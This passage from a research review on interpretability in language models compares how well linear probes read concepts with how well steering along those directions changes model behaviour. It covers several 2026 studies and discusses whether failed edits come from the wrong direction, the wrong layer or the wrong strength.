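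They found the directions in three ways. The simplest was to average the states of places in each country. The second was to train a support vector machine (SVM), a kind of linear classifier. The third was a purpose-built method that approximates how the model turns its state for "Tokyo" into a later state for "Japan". It averages the Jacobians of that computation to get a linear map, then inverts the map to find the direction for Japan in the earlier state. Like the causal probes described earlier, it takes the model's later layers into account.

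In Llama 3.1 8B, the purpose-built directions succeeded as edits 56% of the time, compared with 35% for the SVM, 16% for averaging and 0.14% for random directions. The purpose-built directions also read the hierarchy most accurately, at 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the SVM and 0.40 for averaging, so the three methods ranked in the same order for reading and steering. Across four models and five domains, the purpose-built method was the most accurate in all 20 combinations and steered best in 18. Part of its advantage may come from tuning, because Sakata and colleagues chose its settings partly by steering success on separate examples.

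The poor result for averaging is surprising, because averages made better edits than probe weights in Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness experiments. The push may have been too small. The average states for two countries probably point in nearly the same direction. If we scale both to length 1 and their cosine is 0.98, their difference has a length of only 0.2, compared with 1.41 if they were at right angles. In a follow-up test on locations, averaging was the best method at preserving predictions that should stay the same and the worst at changing those that should change, as we'd expect from a weak push.

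Accuracy was much less useful for predicting which models and domains would respond to the purpose-built edits. Across the 20 combinations of model and domain, the correlation between accuracy and steering success, calculated from the published scores, is 0.62, but it falls to 0.14 without research topics, the domain where both were lowest. In Qwen3 14B, the method's accuracy on the classification of organisms was 0.80, but only 12% of its edits succeeded. When Sakata and colleagues applied directions from one domain to another in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but steering success dropped sharply.

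*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (Wang and Gao, 2026) reports another success, in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Wang and Gao trained a probe to read the positions of objects in simple 3D scenes. From its weights, they built a direction that should change the probe's reading of left-right position and leave the other coordinates alone. They added this direction to an object's state at layer 12, ran the model again and took another reading with the probe. The reading moved the intended way in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for an orthogonal vector of the same length.

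However, Wang and Gao measured only the probe's reading, and they built the control vector so that the probe's weights would give it zero. The edit was therefore likely to beat that control from the start. About a third of the intended shift appeared in the reading, so the model didn't immediately erase the change. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's answers about the scene would change.

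A removal test provides stronger evidence of an effect on behaviour. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, which handles both text and images. They took the mean difference between its vectors for text tokens and image tokens, and projected it out of the hidden states at one layer while the model solved text-only problems. Accuracy fell by 27.6 points on navigation problems and rose by 5.6 points on Boolean logic. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. In LLaMA-7B, a similar model without image training, removing the same direction lowered navigation accuracy by only 2.0 points.

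This edit didn't depend on a probe for spatial reasoning, and where such probes did work, they weren't a reliable guide to which edits would succeed. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes could detect spatial information in the understanding pathway, but none of the directions or subspaces the team removed there affected spatial problems selectively, while removing a single direction from the generation pathway did.

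### The cases side by side

The table also includes *Stories in Space*, in which Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. They steered the ratings with probe weights and mean differences.

| Case | How well the concept could be read | Result of the edit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galeone and colleagues, output format | AUROC about 1 | Answers with code fences fell from 100% to 0% | None of 100 random directions worked |
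| Same study, invented entities, cautious words | AUROC about 1 | Made-up answers fell from about 70% to 40% | No refusals on 50 real entities |
| Same study, invented entities, mean difference | AUROC 1.000 | Fewer refusals, the opposite of the aim | Cautious words worked better |
| Roy and colleagues, trivia mistakes | AUROC 0.58 to 0.73 | No mistakes corrected | Same result in seven models at six strengths |
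| Liu, medical mistakes | 81.5% accuracy | Accuracy changed by −0.2 points | Majority vote gained 7.4 points |
| Wang and colleagues, joy at layer 27 | Best of 28 layers | Joy score rose by 0.02 | Random direction: +0.02 |
| Same study, joy at four earlier layers | Below the peak | Joy score rose by 0.55 | Random direction: −0.10 |
| Bourrel and colleagues, gender in Whisper | Best F1 score 0.94 (chance 0.50) | Word errors fell by 0.24 points | Same recordings without the edit |
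| Same study, gender in Wav2Vec2 | Best F1 score 0.92 (chance 0.50) | Word errors rose by 0.12 points | Same recordings without the edit |
| Bigelow and colleagues, emotion, probe weights at one layer | Typical error 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Ineffective | Mean difference worked at one layer |
| Wang and Gao, object position | Best layer on held-out data | Probe's reading moved correctly in 54 of 60 trials | Orthogonal vector: 29 of 60 |
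| Sakata and colleagues, purpose-built direction | 0.75 accuracy | 0.56 success | Random directions: 0.0014 |
| Same study, SVM | 0.55 accuracy | 0.35 success | As above |
| Same study, averaging | 0.40 accuracy | 0.16 success | As above |

The detection scores in the first column don't separate the successful edits from the failed ones. Among the edits whose probes had perfect detection, one succeeded completely, one succeeded partially and one backfired. The kind of task seems to matter more. Edits mostly worked when they pushed every text towards a target known in advance, such as a clean format, a joyful tone or a named country. The three attempts to correct mistakes, in trivia, medicine and speech recognition, achieved little or nothing.

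### Wrong direction, wrong layer or wrong strength?

To test whether an edit failed because of its direction, we can change the direction and keep everything else the same. Bigelow and colleagues came close to doing this. When they steered at a single layer, probe weights were ineffective but the mean difference worked, so editing only one layer can't fully explain the failure. But a bad choice of direction is an unlikely explanation for Liu's results. Liu tried mean differences, probe weights, vectors from the end of the question and subspaces of up to five dimensions, and none gave a reliable gain.

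Repeating an edit at different layers can show whether it failed because of the layer chosen. The choice of layer explains the failure at layer 27 in Qwen2.5-Omni, where similar edits worked at earlier layers. It doesn't explain Liu's results, which were no better with edits to three or five layers at once, or with edits at various layers from 5 to 18 of a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Roy and colleagues edited a single layer and position, so a poor location could still explain their result.

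Researchers also need to test a range of strengths, because the response can change abruptly. In the format experiment, every answer still had code fences at strengths below 2.5, and none did above 3.5, so a researcher who stopped at 2 would have reported a complete failure. Excessive strengths damage the output instead, as when Gemma just repeated the word "Paris".

Counting how many answers change, as well as how many improve, helps to tell a weak edit from a misdirected one. Liu tried strengths from 0.5 to 3. At 1.5, the push was about 17% as long as the hidden state. In the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, 38% to 56% of answers changed at that strength. These edits were strong enough to affect the model, but they broke at least as many answers as they fixed. The same code could steer refusal, so a programming error is unlikely. We don't have a similar count for Roy and colleagues'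 edits, so we can't rule out that those edits were too weak.

### Do later layers undo the edit?

A network's later layers might also counteract an edit. Bigelow and colleagues give this as the reason probe weights failed at a single layer. Adding the vectors at seven layers at once solved the problem.

Their explanation is plausible, but the results fit others too. Later layers didn't undo the edit along the mean difference, so if they correct edits at all, they correct only some. They may instead respond less to the probe's direction, in which case there would be nothing to undo. Steering at seven layers also pushes the state several times, so a single push of the same total size might have worked as well. Measuring how much of each edit remains at every later layer would help decide between these explanations.

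Bourrel and colleagues made such measurements with a probe at each layer. In Wav2Vec2, they used a probe direction to push recordings of men towards the female average. At the next layer, the share that a probe classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%. By the last layer, the share was 40.6%, almost the same as the 39.7% without the edit, and the model made slightly more word errors than before. Later layers seem to have removed the change. But the last probe misclassified about 40% of the unedited recordings, so it may have been too inaccurate to detect whatever remained.

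In Whisper, a similar edit lasted. The share rose from 5.5% to 99.9% at the next layer and was still 96.5% at the last layer, compared with 5.1% without the edit. Yet word errors fell by only 0.24 points. The edit that helped most, which was for Spanish speakers, had raised the share that a probe classified as English from 2.8% to only 47.2%. Later layers may undo some edits, but an edit can also last to the final layer and barely reduce errors. The models' errors may not depend much on gender information, in which case no change to it would help.

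### Mistakes that no single vector can correct

Adding the same vector to every state may be the wrong kind of edit for correcting mistakes. Suppose a model gets two questions wrong, and the right answers were A to the first and B to the second. A vector that always raises the score of A relative to B by the same amount can fix the first answer, but it makes the second one worse. To fix both, the vector would need opposite effects on the two questions. This is possible because the later layers of a transformer respond differently to different texts, and Sadeghi and Becker's fixed vectors did raise the log-probability of true answers to varied questions. But correcting different mistakes with one vector is much harder than making every text more joyful.

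Liu's results fit this explanation. Steering shifted the answers towards one multiple-choice option, which then made up 33% to 52% of all answers. We'd expect this from a vector that favours a particular letter. A probe's confidence on a question also didn't correlate with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002).

The most direct test is to let the edit depend on the hidden state. Liu trained a small neural network to compute a different change for each hidden state, using the same examples of correct answers and overthinking. It fixed 140 answers and broke 104, a gain of 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.025). After so many other attempts, a single p-value of that size is only suggestive. Liu describes this edit as non-linear, but it is also the first whose direction can vary freely from one question to the next. A linear map of the hidden state could vary its edit in this way too,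 and Liu hasn't yet tested methods that learn one, so we can't tell whether the gain came from non-linearity or just from letting the edit depend on the question.
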